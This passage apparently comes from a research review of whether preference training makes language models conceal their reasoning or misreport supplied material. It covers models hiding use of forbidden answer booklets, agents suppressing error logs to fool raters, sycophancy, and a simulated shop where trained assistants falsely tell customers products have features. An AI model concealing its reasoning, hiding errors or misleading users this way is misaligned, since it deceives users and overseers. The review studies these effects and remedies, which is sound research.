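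A model could also copy the answer and disclose the copying. That response is more faithful, but it shows the student that the model broke the rule, so the student will probably mark it down. Ferreira and colleagues based their experiment on this argument, and the reward model they examined did score correct answers lower on average when the response disclosed the use of the booklet.

The argument applies only if the rater would object to the influence. If the student had allowed the booklet, the model could say "I followed the worked example" without penalty, and saying so might even make the answer more convincing.

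*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* makes the broader claim that RLHF in effect optimises for plausibility, because it rewards whatever seems coherent to an evaluator. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* uses the term "faithfulness bias" for a reward model's tendency to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. But *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* points out that models learn to sound human from human text, so their explanations would be plausible even without preference training. Finding plausible but unfaithful explanations in a chat model therefore doesn't show that preference optimisation caused them.

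### How rewards change the odds

How far training moves a model towards concealment depends on the difference in reward and on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability of response y before training and π(y) is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

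average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

so a smaller β allows more drift in exchange for reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution as

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best choice, substitute it into the quantity being maximised, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*. DPO aims at the same optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) applies the formula to training on a language model's judgments in place of people's.

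Suppose a model has copied from the booklet. Before training, it admits this with probability 0.6, for a reward of 1, and conceals it with probability 0.4, for a reward of 2. At β = 1, admitting has a weight of 0.6 × e¹ ≈ 1.63 and concealing has a weight of 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96, so training raises the probability of concealment to 2.96/4.59, or about 64 per cent. At β = 0.5, training raises it to about 83 per cent.

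The penalty for drift keeps concealment below 100 per cent. At β = 1, a model that always concealed would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.92, for a net of 1.08. A model that concealed 64 per cent of the time would net 1.52.

Now suppose someone audits the responses, perhaps by running the same problem without the booklet. The audit catches concealment with probability q and subtracts 4 points when it does, so concealing earns 2 − 4q on average. This equals the frank response's reward of 1 when q = 0.25, so stronger optimisation makes concealment more common when q is below 0.25 and rarer when q is above it. At q = 0.5, for example, training reduces concealment from 40 per cent to about 20 per cent at β = 1 and to about 8 per cent at β = 0.5. The threshold is the reward gap divided by the penalty, so a severe enough penalty can make concealment rarer even if detection is infrequent.

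Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a version of this calculation for any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Here p is the share of responses that show the behaviour before training, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, and m₀ is the average over the others. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. How common it becomes also depends on p. If 1 per cent of responses concealed the copying at first, the rewards in the example would raise that to only 2.7 per cent at β = 1.

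Strong optimisation can also make a rare kind of response common. Suppose concealing responses usually earn 0, but one in a hundred is so persuasive that it earns 5. Their average reward is 0.05, well below the frank response's 1, and at β = 1 concealment falls from 40 to 38 per cent. At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, it rises to 95 per cent, nearly all of it the persuasive kind, although a developer who compared only average rewards would have predicted a fall.

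Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy. They used public reward models to score responses to factual questions on which the user had pushed a wrong answer, comparing 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers sampled many responses and kept the one the reward model scored highest, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

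The formula describes an ideal endpoint, which real training only approximates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that periodically resetting the reference model produced much higher true rewards at about the same reward-model score, which the formula doesn't predict. The formula also assigns probabilities to texts, not to the computations behind them. It can predict how often a model will admit to copying, but if copying and honest work produce the same derivation, it can't predict which the model will do.

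### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about raters who don't see everything. In its set-up, an AI agent acts on a computer and the rater sees only a record, such as a log. The rater forms a belief about what happened and judges each record by its expected value under that belief. The rater's choices between records follow the Bradley–Terry model. The training algorithm wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything. The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons, and that the same events always produce the same record. Under these assumptions, training maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is.

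Let J be the true average value of the behaviour and J_obs its apparent value. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the behaviour and E⁻ is the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Suppose training settles on behaviour that looks better than the best available behaviour but is really worse. J_obs is then higher and J lower, so E⁺ − E⁻ must have grown, which means that E⁺ rose, E⁻ fell, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when overestimation rises along with apparent value. They call it overjustification when the agent reduces underestimation at the expense of true value. Their theorem states that at least one of the two must occur.

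In their main example, the agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11, and a failed one brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the rater dislikes the hiding, and it leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. If the rater believes with probability s that such a log conceals a failure, the log's apparent value is

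(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−4 − r) = 1 − s(5 + r).

This beats a visible failure, valued at −4, whenever s < 5/(5 + r). If r is 5, the threshold is 0.5. A rater with a suspicion of 0.2 values the log at −1, which is higher than −4, so the agent learns to hide errors even though the hidden failure is really worth −9. In simulations, the agent switched from hiding errors to reporting them at the predicted threshold.

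Too much suspicion causes overjustification. Suppose the CUDA installation has only a 20 per cent chance of success, so the best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, for a value of 1. If the rater's suspicion is 0.6, the rater values stopping at −5. Trying the installation with error messages on is worth −1 on average, and the rater values it correctly because they won't misread the log. Training therefore favours the attempt, even though it will probably fail.

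In another of their examples, the agent prints a long log that the rater would rather not read, because a short one might suggest that it skipped a step. If a chat model similarly padded its answers with unnecessary working to reassure users, those answers could take longer to check.

The theorem covers only losses of something the rater values. If the student wants a correct answer and doesn't care about the method, copying does no harm by the student's standard, however misleading the derivation is. The theorem also assumes that the rater doesn't know how the agent tends to behave. A rater who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly would give accurate feedback on average, even without a log, though Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

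The result also applies to DPO, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Accounting for the rater's blind spots in the training algorithm produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. But to do this, developers would need to know what raters believe about the things raters can't see.

### Optimising an imperfect score

Even if raters saw everything, a reward model would reproduce their judgments imperfectly. Reward over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the reward model's score while response quality levels off or falls.

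Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large reward model in place of human raters. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the large model's score as the measure of true quality. One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality then followed the curve

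R = d(a − bd), with d = √KL,

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to its starting level at d = 10. With reinforcement learning, quality also rose and then fell, though the curve had a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

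Adding comparisons raises the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. Their theory implies that developers should increase K only in proportion to log M, since optimising further risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

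The effect of optimisation also depends on the kind of error in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treated the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough, stronger optimisation can improve quality without limit. If extreme errors are more common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with no gain in quality. Extreme errors seemed rare enough in the two reward models they tested, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. In the booklet example they clearly aren't, because the reward is too high precisely when the model conceals its copying.

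That error would remain even if the reward model matched human raters' judgments perfectly. Gao and colleagues' large reward model also scored only text, so it would not have detected concealed copying. More comparisons from the same raters can reduce the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, but nobody can tell from those comparisons how the model got its answer.

Theory gives conflicting guidance on whether the problem grows with capability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identified conditions under which endlessly optimising an incomplete objective makes overall outcomes arbitrarily bad. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective causes catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right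 amount gives valuable outcomes. Such an objective could leave out faithfulness. But developers can update their objectives over time, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found can give better results.

Gao and colleagues saw no such growth when they compared chat models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence in both, and the gap between the two reward scores was about the same. In the 2024 study of DPO, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. These results concern small models and general quality, so they are weak evidence about faithfulness in current systems.

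### Why preference training could help

People who have to act on an answer have good reason to prefer one they can follow. Suppose a tenant asks whether the lease allows early termination. Initially, 30 per cent of the model's responses quote the relevant clause and give its page, and tenants value these responses one point more than the others. By the same formula as before, the share rises to 54 per cent at β = 1 and to 76 per cent at β = 0.5. Here, optimising for approval gives more tenants a quick way to check the answer.

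How much training on tenants' ratings makes answers easier to check depends on whether tenants look up the cited pages. If they do, a false citation lowers the reward. If they just like to see citations, true and false ones earn the same reward, and training increases both. More tenants would then accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game addresses this by training directly on whether a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

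Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people may get worse at checking AI agents the more they use them. A tired overseer may approve any fluent plan, and if developers train on those approvals, the system learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. They hypothesize this feedback loop but did not measure it. In the audit example, it would lower q, perhaps below the threshold of 0.25. They respond to the objection that users can give low ratings to outputs that make oversight harder by arguing that users often prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when these encourage too much reliance. They therefore argue that developers need to compare approvals with independent measures of how well people are checking.

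Raters with more information can reward faithfulness directly. For example, a tenant who has the lease can mark down an answer that misquotes it. Ferreira and colleagues propose telling the reward model whether the forbidden material changed the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) used rewards based on how changes to the input affected the answer. The models learned to disclose influential factors and omit irrelevant ones, though their explanations became shorter and might leave out context that an overseer needs. The result shows that a model can become more faithful under strong optimisation if the reward depends on faithfulness, but it isn't evidence about ordinary preference training, because this reward doesn't measure anyone's approval.

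Another argument comes from comparing preference optimisation with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer. A derivation in plain English then earns the same reward as one in private shorthand that reaches the same answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the possibility that heavy reinforcement learning will make chains of thought drift away from legible English. Equal rewards alone don't cause this drift, since the formula then leaves the proportions of the two styles unchanged. But if shorthand gets slightly more answers right, the reward includes no penalty to discourage it, whereas a rater who dislikes gibberish would mark it down.

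Outcome-based training doesn't penalise a model for admitting that it used the booklet, either. According to the same talk, optimising chains of thought to look nice can make them harder to monitor. Preference optimisation could therefore produce clearer but less candid reasoning than outcome-based training. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* shows that monitoring works only if the text contains the relevant information and the monitor can extract it. Penalising admissions removes some of that information, while rewarding clarity makes the rest easier to extract.

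### What each side predicts

Both sides can accept the same mathematics. Their predictions differ because they disagree about what raters reward in practice and how often raters catch misreporting.

| Test | Prediction if raters mostly reward appearances | Prediction if raters mostly reward what they can check |
|---|---|---|
| A hint that raters would object to using | Models mention it less often as optimisation gets stronger | Models mention it at least as often |
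| A hint that nobody minds | Little change | Little change, or more mentions |
| Claims about a document the rater has read | Fewer errors of the kinds raters notice; others remain | Fewer errors overall |
| Claims about a document the rater hasn't read | More errors, where the errors please raters | Fewer errors, if careful habits carry over |
| Wrong answers shown to a judge with little time | A higher false acceptance rate | A lower false acceptance rate |
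| Comparison with training only on correct answers | Preference training gives less candid reasoning | Preference training gives more readable reasoning |

The harmless hint is a useful control. If models stop mentioning harmless and objectionable hints at the same rate, the cause is probably something other than a penalty for admissions, perhaps shorter answers.

The strong claim holds only if greater capability makes concealment more rewarding or harder to catch. A better model might well write a more convincing false derivation, but it would also need to copy from an answer key less often.

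## Training experiments on faithfulness to the material supplied

Researchers have tested models before and after a stage of training to see how it changes their use of supplied material, such as news articles, product tables and passages containing deliberate errors. Faithfulness fell in some experiments and rose in others, depending mostly on what the training rewarded.

### Instruction tuning and grounding

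Wu and colleagues tested whether learning to follow open-ended instructions makes a model less faithful to a source text. They first trained LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, to answer questions and write summaries from source texts. They then trained it on about 257,000 instructions and responses from public collections, including conversations with chatbots.

Training on the instruction data raised the model's instruction-following score, as judged by GPT-4, from 0.30 to 0.74. On tasks where the model answered in its own words, its grounding score fell from 0.82 to 0.55. These answers overlapped with the reference answers almost as much as before (0.32, down from 0.34), so the model may have been adding unsupported material rather than losing the right content. When the task was to copy a phrase from the text, grounding fell only a little.

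Longer answers explain part of the loss of grounding. Responses in the instruction data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 76 for the news summaries in the earlier training. Grounding dropped substantially even when responses were no longer than the reference answer, but it dropped more when they were over 100 tokens longer.

Forgetting could explain some of the rest. The researchers had removed examples with source texts from the instruction data, so the model got no practice at keeping to a source text during that training. But the test prompts told the model not to add information beyond the text, and one would expect a model that had become much better at following instructions to follow that one.

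Wu and colleagues also found the reverse trade-off when they trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA-7B, on the source-based tasks. Its grounding score on tasks it had to answer in its own words rose from 0.43 to 0.82, partly because the prompt format had been new to it, but its instruction-following score fell from 0.79 to 0.49. In a further check on one set of instructions, the instruction-following score fell by 37 per cent overall but by 22 per cent among responses whose length had hardly changed, so shorter answers probably account for some of the loss.

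Mixing the two kinds of data avoided most of the damage, with scores of 0.80 for grounding and 0.75 for instruction following. The researchers improved on this with a method they call RESET. Starting from the model trained on mixed data, they sampled several responses to each prompt and gave each response the score

task performance + 2 × (instruction following or grounding),

using whichever of the two measures suited the prompt. They then trained the model on the best response to each prompt. With only 2,000 of these responses, the better version of RESET reached 0.92 for grounding and 0.77 for instruction following, close to Vicuna's original 0.79. On a set of summaries that they had kept out of the training data, grounding was 0.95, compared with 0.80 for mixing alone. But they selected responses with the same grounding measure they used in the test, so the model may partly have learned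 to suit the measure.

These results concern instruction tuning, not preference optimisation. The remedy, RESET, involved rating the model's own responses and keeping the best, which is closer to preference optimisation than the training that caused the problem was. LLaMA-7B is also small and old, and Wu and colleagues caution that their findings are speculative for newer models.

### A reward for satisfied customers

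The clearest evidence that preference optimisation can make a model misreport its input comes from a simulated shop. A customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and sees at most their prices. The assistant also has a table of each product's features, some marked "not specified". The customer needs one feature, perhaps 8K resolution, and asks the assistant about it before deciding what to buy.

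In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built this shop and used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the customer. The customer model compared pairs of conversations and chose the more satisfying one in each pair, before seeing whether the purchase had the feature. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

For *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tested these models on 3,600 scenarios. In each scenario, they made the requested feature of the cheapest product present, unspecified or absent, and kept everything else the same. Another model then classified what the assistant claimed. The table shows how often, in per cent, the assistant claimed the product had the feature.

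| The feature in the assistant's table | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Unspecified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

The three conditions were equally common in the test, so a "yes" from Llama-3-8b would have been correct 73 per cent of the time before training and 39 per cent afterwards. A "no" was about as reliable after training (79 per cent) as before (75 per cent), but the model gave that answer less than half as often.

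Training seems to have changed the assistant's claims more than its beliefs. The Bullshit Index, which measures how little a model's claims depend on what it believes, rose by 0.285 on a scale of 0 to 1. After training, the assistant often told customers that a product had a feature even when its own multiple-choice answers gave this a low probability. The claims also suggest that the model kept some information about the features, since Llama-3-8b said "yes" 98 per cent of the time when the feature was present and 68 per cent when it was absent. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. This conclusion depends on multiple-choice answers being a fair measure of belief.

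The researchers also measured what the advice was worth to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays £500 when a suitable television costs £400 scores 0.8.

They then estimated how much each kind of misleading language lowered this score, holding the other kinds constant. Paltering, which means misleading with true statements, was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, nearly the whole value of a good purchase. Paltering also became about 58 percentage points more common. Unsupported claims rose by about 56 points, but the loss associated with each stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

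Real people did no better with the trained assistant than the simulated customers did. In a study with 200 participants, Liang and colleagues showed some of them responses from a Llama-3-8b trained with DPO on immediate satisfaction. These participants rated the service 3.74 out of 5 right after deciding, and 2.65 after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Their purchases scored −0.16 on average, so they would have done better to buy nothing.

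The effect was much smaller outside the shopping scenario. On BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, Liang and colleagues found that empty rhetoric, paltering, vague wording and unsupported claims each rose by about 8 to 10 points. On political questions, the increases were about 4 to 10 points. People often disagree about how to apply these labels, so shifts of this size are harder to interpret than the false claims about televisions.

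The *RLHS* experiments found almost no change in the average score for hallucination (making things up) on TrustLLM, a general benchmark: it went from 0.44 to 0.43. The score for summaries, the part closest to faithfulness to input, went from 0.42 to 0.43. Learning to misreport product tables apparently had little effect on the model's summaries of other texts.

### How closely the shop resembles commercial training

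The timing of the feedback is realistic, because a user who clicks a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation usually hasn't yet acted on the answer. Liang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, companies training shopping and advice chatbots rely on users' immediate satisfaction, and give Amazon's Rufus as an example. It is also realistic that the customer can't see the product table, since people often ask an assistant because they lack the information. Lang and colleagues' theory describes this situation, in which raters see only part of what happened.

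Other features of the experiment made misreporting unusually likely to be rewarded. Every training conversation was about a purchase, so a false "yes" was often the most pleasing reply. The customer had no way to check it, and no other reward or penalty depended on accuracy. Commercial developers train on many kinds of request, and some of their rewards depend on correctness. Many of their users can also check the answer against the document.

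Training on a mixture of signals doesn't guarantee that a model won't be sycophantic, as OpenAI found when it released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in 2025. But the 84.5 per cent figure from the shop experiment is an estimate of what preference optimisation does when a false claim pleases users and nobody checks it. It doesn't measure how often commercial models make such claims.

Liang and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On BullshitEval scenarios in which the assistant knew of a weakness in the product, both had Bullshit Index scores above 0.95, close to complete indifference to truth. These scores can't be attributed to preference optimisation, because there were no versions of the two models without it to compare. The index may also be misleading here, because all the scenarios involved bad news and the models' beliefs may have varied too little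 to show a correlation with their claims.

### Asking customers later

If the problem is that customers give feedback too early, developers could collect it later, when customers know how their purchases turned out. But this is slow, and it is hard to justify letting people make bad purchases for training data. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome. Once the simulated customer has made a decision, a model predicts the result, and the customer rates the conversation after seeing it.

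The difference comes down to whose probabilities determine the rating. In simplified form,

immediate rating = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight rating = Σ P(s) × U(s),

where s is a possible state of the product, U(s) is what the customer's decision is worth in that state, b(s) is the probability the customer gives it after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability the simulator gives it. The assistant's words can change b(s) but not P(s).

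Suppose a television's resolution isn't specified and 30 per cent of such televisions have 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, the customer expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying, so doesn't buy and gets 0. If the assistant says that the television has 8K, the customer becomes 90 per cent sure, expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and buys. Immediate feedback therefore favours the false answer by 0.8. Hindsight feedback favours the honest answer by 0.4, because the purchase is worth −0.4 on average in the simulated outcomes.

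The simulator doesn't have to be perfect for this to help, because the assistant can't improve the predicted outcome by describing the television more warmly. But a bad simulator can still reward bad advice. If it estimated that 60 per cent of such televisions had 8K, it would value the purchase at 0.2, and the false "yes" would again score highest.

In the study with people, hindsight training made the assistant far more useful without making it noticeably less pleasant to deal with:

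| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants first rated the two assistants almost equally, so a developer looking only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Training with hindsight feedback also helped outside the shop setting, raising the TrustLLM score for summaries from 0.42 to 0.51.

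The method works only when the outcome reveals the error. A buyer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution, but a tenant given a wrong summary of the break clause may not learn of the mistake for years. The student whose model copied from the answer booklet may never discover the copying, because the answer was correct. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long, complicated consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

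### Which stage adds the false claims

The shop experiment isolates preference optimisation, but most comparisons start from a base model and include supervised training as well. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters after each stage of training. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had compared pairs of responses. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained one copy of the resulting model with DPO and another with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF.

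Both versions did worse than the base model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and supervised training contributed most to the loss. The paper's text gives an average fall in accuracy of 25 per cent, but in a figure caption truthfulness "slightly decreases". These descriptions are consistent if the 25 per cent is relative to the starting accuracy, as the paper's other percentages appear to be. Its 31 per cent improvement in ethics, for example, is a fall in the error rate from 56.8 to about 39 per cent. If accuracy started at 28 per cent, a 25 per cent fall would take it to 21 per cent, a loss of only 7 points.

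Raters' preferences may still have contributed, because the models imitated responses that raters had preferred, so supervised training also passed on some of what raters like. How much each training stage contributed also depended on the behaviour. When Li and colleagues gave a model private details and asked it not to reveal them, it leaked them more often after training, and most of that increase came from PPO and DPO.

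Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found a similar pattern in a much larger model, Llama-2 70B. They had it write biographies and counted how many facts in each were correct.

| | Share of facts correct | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with worked examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After supervised training | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
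| After DPO as well | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |

Supervised training accounts for 8.4 of the 10.8 points lost. DPO made the biographies about a fifth longer, adding 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 false ones to the average biography. On two other sets of factual questions, DPO raised the share of correct facts from 38.6 to 41.6 per cent on one and lowered it from 54.4 to 52.9 per cent on the other. The number of false facts per response rose on both, so a reader had more errors to find even where that share improved. The comparisons used for DPO came from the model's own ratings of its responses, not from people.

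A smaller experiment suggests why good training data can make a model less accurate. Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B a search tool, which raised the accuracy of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4 per cent. They then trained the model to imitate these biographies without the tool. Its accuracy fell to 35.7 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent when it was trained on biographies it had written without search. When they used DPO to favour the search-assisted biographies over the unassisted ones, accuracy dropped to 23.5 per cent. They attribute these results to the model learning to make claims it lacked the information to support. When they instead used DPO on pairs of the model's own unassisted biographies, ranked by accuracy, it reached 41.6 per cent, a little above the base model.

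*Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024) supports this explanation. It found that instruction tuning works better when the prompt supplies any facts that conflict with what the model has learned, so the model can learn to use them without having to memorise them.

Lin and colleagues based their remedy on the same idea. For factual requests, they replaced the human-written training responses with the base model's own, and they added comparisons based on accuracy to the DPO data. The resulting 70B model got 47.9 per cent of its biographical facts right, compared with 42.3 per cent after standard training and 53.1 per cent for the base model. On general instructions, an automatic judge preferred the new model's responses to the standard model's in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, so the gain in accuracy did not visibly reduce helpfulness.

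TruthfulQA and the biographies test what models say from memory, without a supplied document. They are relevant to faithfulness to input only if the same habits carry over to tasks with a document. A model that has learned to add details it doesn't know might also add details that aren't in a tenant's lease. That would fit Wu and colleagues' results, but neither Lin's group nor Li's tested it.

### Preference optimisation that rewards faithfulness

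In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used preference optimisation to make models follow a supplied passage more closely. They wrote passages containing a false statement, such as the claim that the English footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United States, and asked questions whose answers depended on it. In each training pair, the preferred response followed the passage and the rejected one gave the real-world answer. The table shows the percentage of the simplest questions on which each of four chat models followed the passage.

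| | Before | After supervised training on the preferred responses | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Supervised training hardly helped, even though it used the same faithful responses. Bi and colleagues think DPO worked better because it also shows the model what to avoid. The DPO-trained models followed the passage 89 to 98 per cent of the time on altered passages from another dataset, so the effect carried over beyond the training set. When they answered TruthfulQA without a passage, their scores changed by at most a little over two points.

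So DPO doesn't inherently make a model less faithful. But Bi and colleagues labelled the faithful response as the preferred one in every pair without asking ordinary raters, who might have chosen differently. A rater who hasn't seen the passage would probably choose the answer that is true of the real Bobby Moore. The researchers also tested mainly passages that conflict with what the model learned in training, and say they have yet to test the method extensively on ordinary document searches, where the passage is usually right.

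### Is following a false passage a virtue?

Bobby Moore was not American, so it isn't obvious that a model has improved if it says he was. The right behaviour depends on the request. If a tenant asks what deposit the lease requires, the model should give the figure in the lease even if it looks like a misprint. If a user asks for the capital of France and adds that their brother thinks it is London, the model should say Paris. *Task Matters* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on different tasks. Conflicts between a text and the model's knowledge did little harm on tasks that required little knowledge, but a lot of harm on tasks that required much more. Always following the text can cause errors, and so can always trusting the model's memory.

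This matters for the interpretation of a 2026 comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with false statements such as "The capital of France is London". They used only facts that the model got right without the false statement. They then asked whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was, and calculated

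context-following rate = answers that follow the statement ÷ (answers that follow the statement + answers that keep to the truth).

Most of the tuned models followed false statements less often than their base models did. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed them about 18 percentage points more often. Averaged over all the models, false statements were unusually persuasive when phrased as commands, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", or as appeals to authority. They were unusually weak when they used "might" or reported what someone's brother believes.

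If faithfulness to input means following the context, these results count against tuning. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) takes the opposite view of a similar finding, calling it calibrated to reject a short, unsupported falsehood. In its experiments, tuned models from three families were much more likely than base models to reject a brief false claim. When the same kind of claim came in a coherent passage with supporting evidence, the difference nearly disappeared, and both tuned and base models followed it 88 to 100 per cent of the time.

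*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also found that four of the five models it tested followed a single supplied source at least 94 per cent of the time, whether the source sounded certain or hesitant. That is far above the starting rates of Bi and colleagues' models, possibly because Bi and colleagues made their passages by swapping names in otherwise accurate descriptions. Earlier research cited in *Three Regimes* found that models treat incoherent swaps of this kind as a sign that the text is wrong.

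A low context-following rate is therefore weak evidence that a model misreports documents. It is even weaker evidence about preference optimisation, because Du and colleagues compared only base models with fully tuned ones.

The scoring also makes no allowance for what is often the best response, which is to report the passage accurately and correct it. For example, a model could reply that the passage calls Moore an American but that he was English. Bi and colleagues don't count such a reply as faithful because it contains the real-world answer, and the yes-or-no questions in the 2026 comparison don't allow it. Training models to score well on either test could therefore discourage them from telling a tenant that a term in the lease conflicts with the law.

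## Training experiments on whether models state their real reasons

Unlike a model's claims about a document, its account of its own reasoning can't be checked against a source, so researchers rely on cue tests. Ferreira and colleagues used these tests to study preference optimisation directly, measuring whether models relied on a forbidden cue separately from whether they admitted using it.

### Two tasks with a forbidden cue

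In the first task, Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt contains three problems and the solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve. The model is instructed not to use the solutions.

In the second task, BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or a female pronoun. For example, one sentence is about a client who has heard good things about a toolmaker. The cue is the profession, and the model is instructed not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs. Neither pronoun is correct, so the researchers counted how often the model chose the stereotypical one.

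They then ran every prompt again without the cue, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". This gives a measure of reliance:

reliance = share of cued answers with the cue − share of the same answers without it.

The cued answer is the correct option in Math Book and the stereotypical pronoun in BiasQA. If training makes a model rely on the cue more often and the model still states its real reasons, it should also report using the cue more often, by a similar amount.

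The main model was the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment measures the effect of further optimisation. Even before this, the model was using the forbidden solutions. Its most likely responses were correct on 74.8 per cent of the problems with the solution in the prompt and 56.7 per cent without it, but it admitted using the solution only 1.6 per cent of the time.

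Two public reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, supplied the ratings. To test whether the larger one penalised admissions of using the solutions only because the prompt forbade it, Ferreira and colleagues had another model write correct answers to 200 problems, with and without an admission. When the prompt didn't forbid using the solutions, correct answers scored highly with or without the admission. The larger model was therefore penalising the broken rule rather than admissions in general.

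### More reliance, few admissions

The researchers first tested best-of-16 selection alone, which shows what the reward model favours without changing the chat model. These are the results with the larger reward model, in per cent:

| | One random response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct, with the solution in the prompt | 75.2 | 93.6 |
| Math Book: correct, without it | 56.4 | 78.6 |
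| Math Book: admits using the solution | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| BiasQA: stereotypical, with the profession in the prompt | 56.7 | 72.4 |
| BiasQA: stereotypical, without it | 49.1 | 51.5 |
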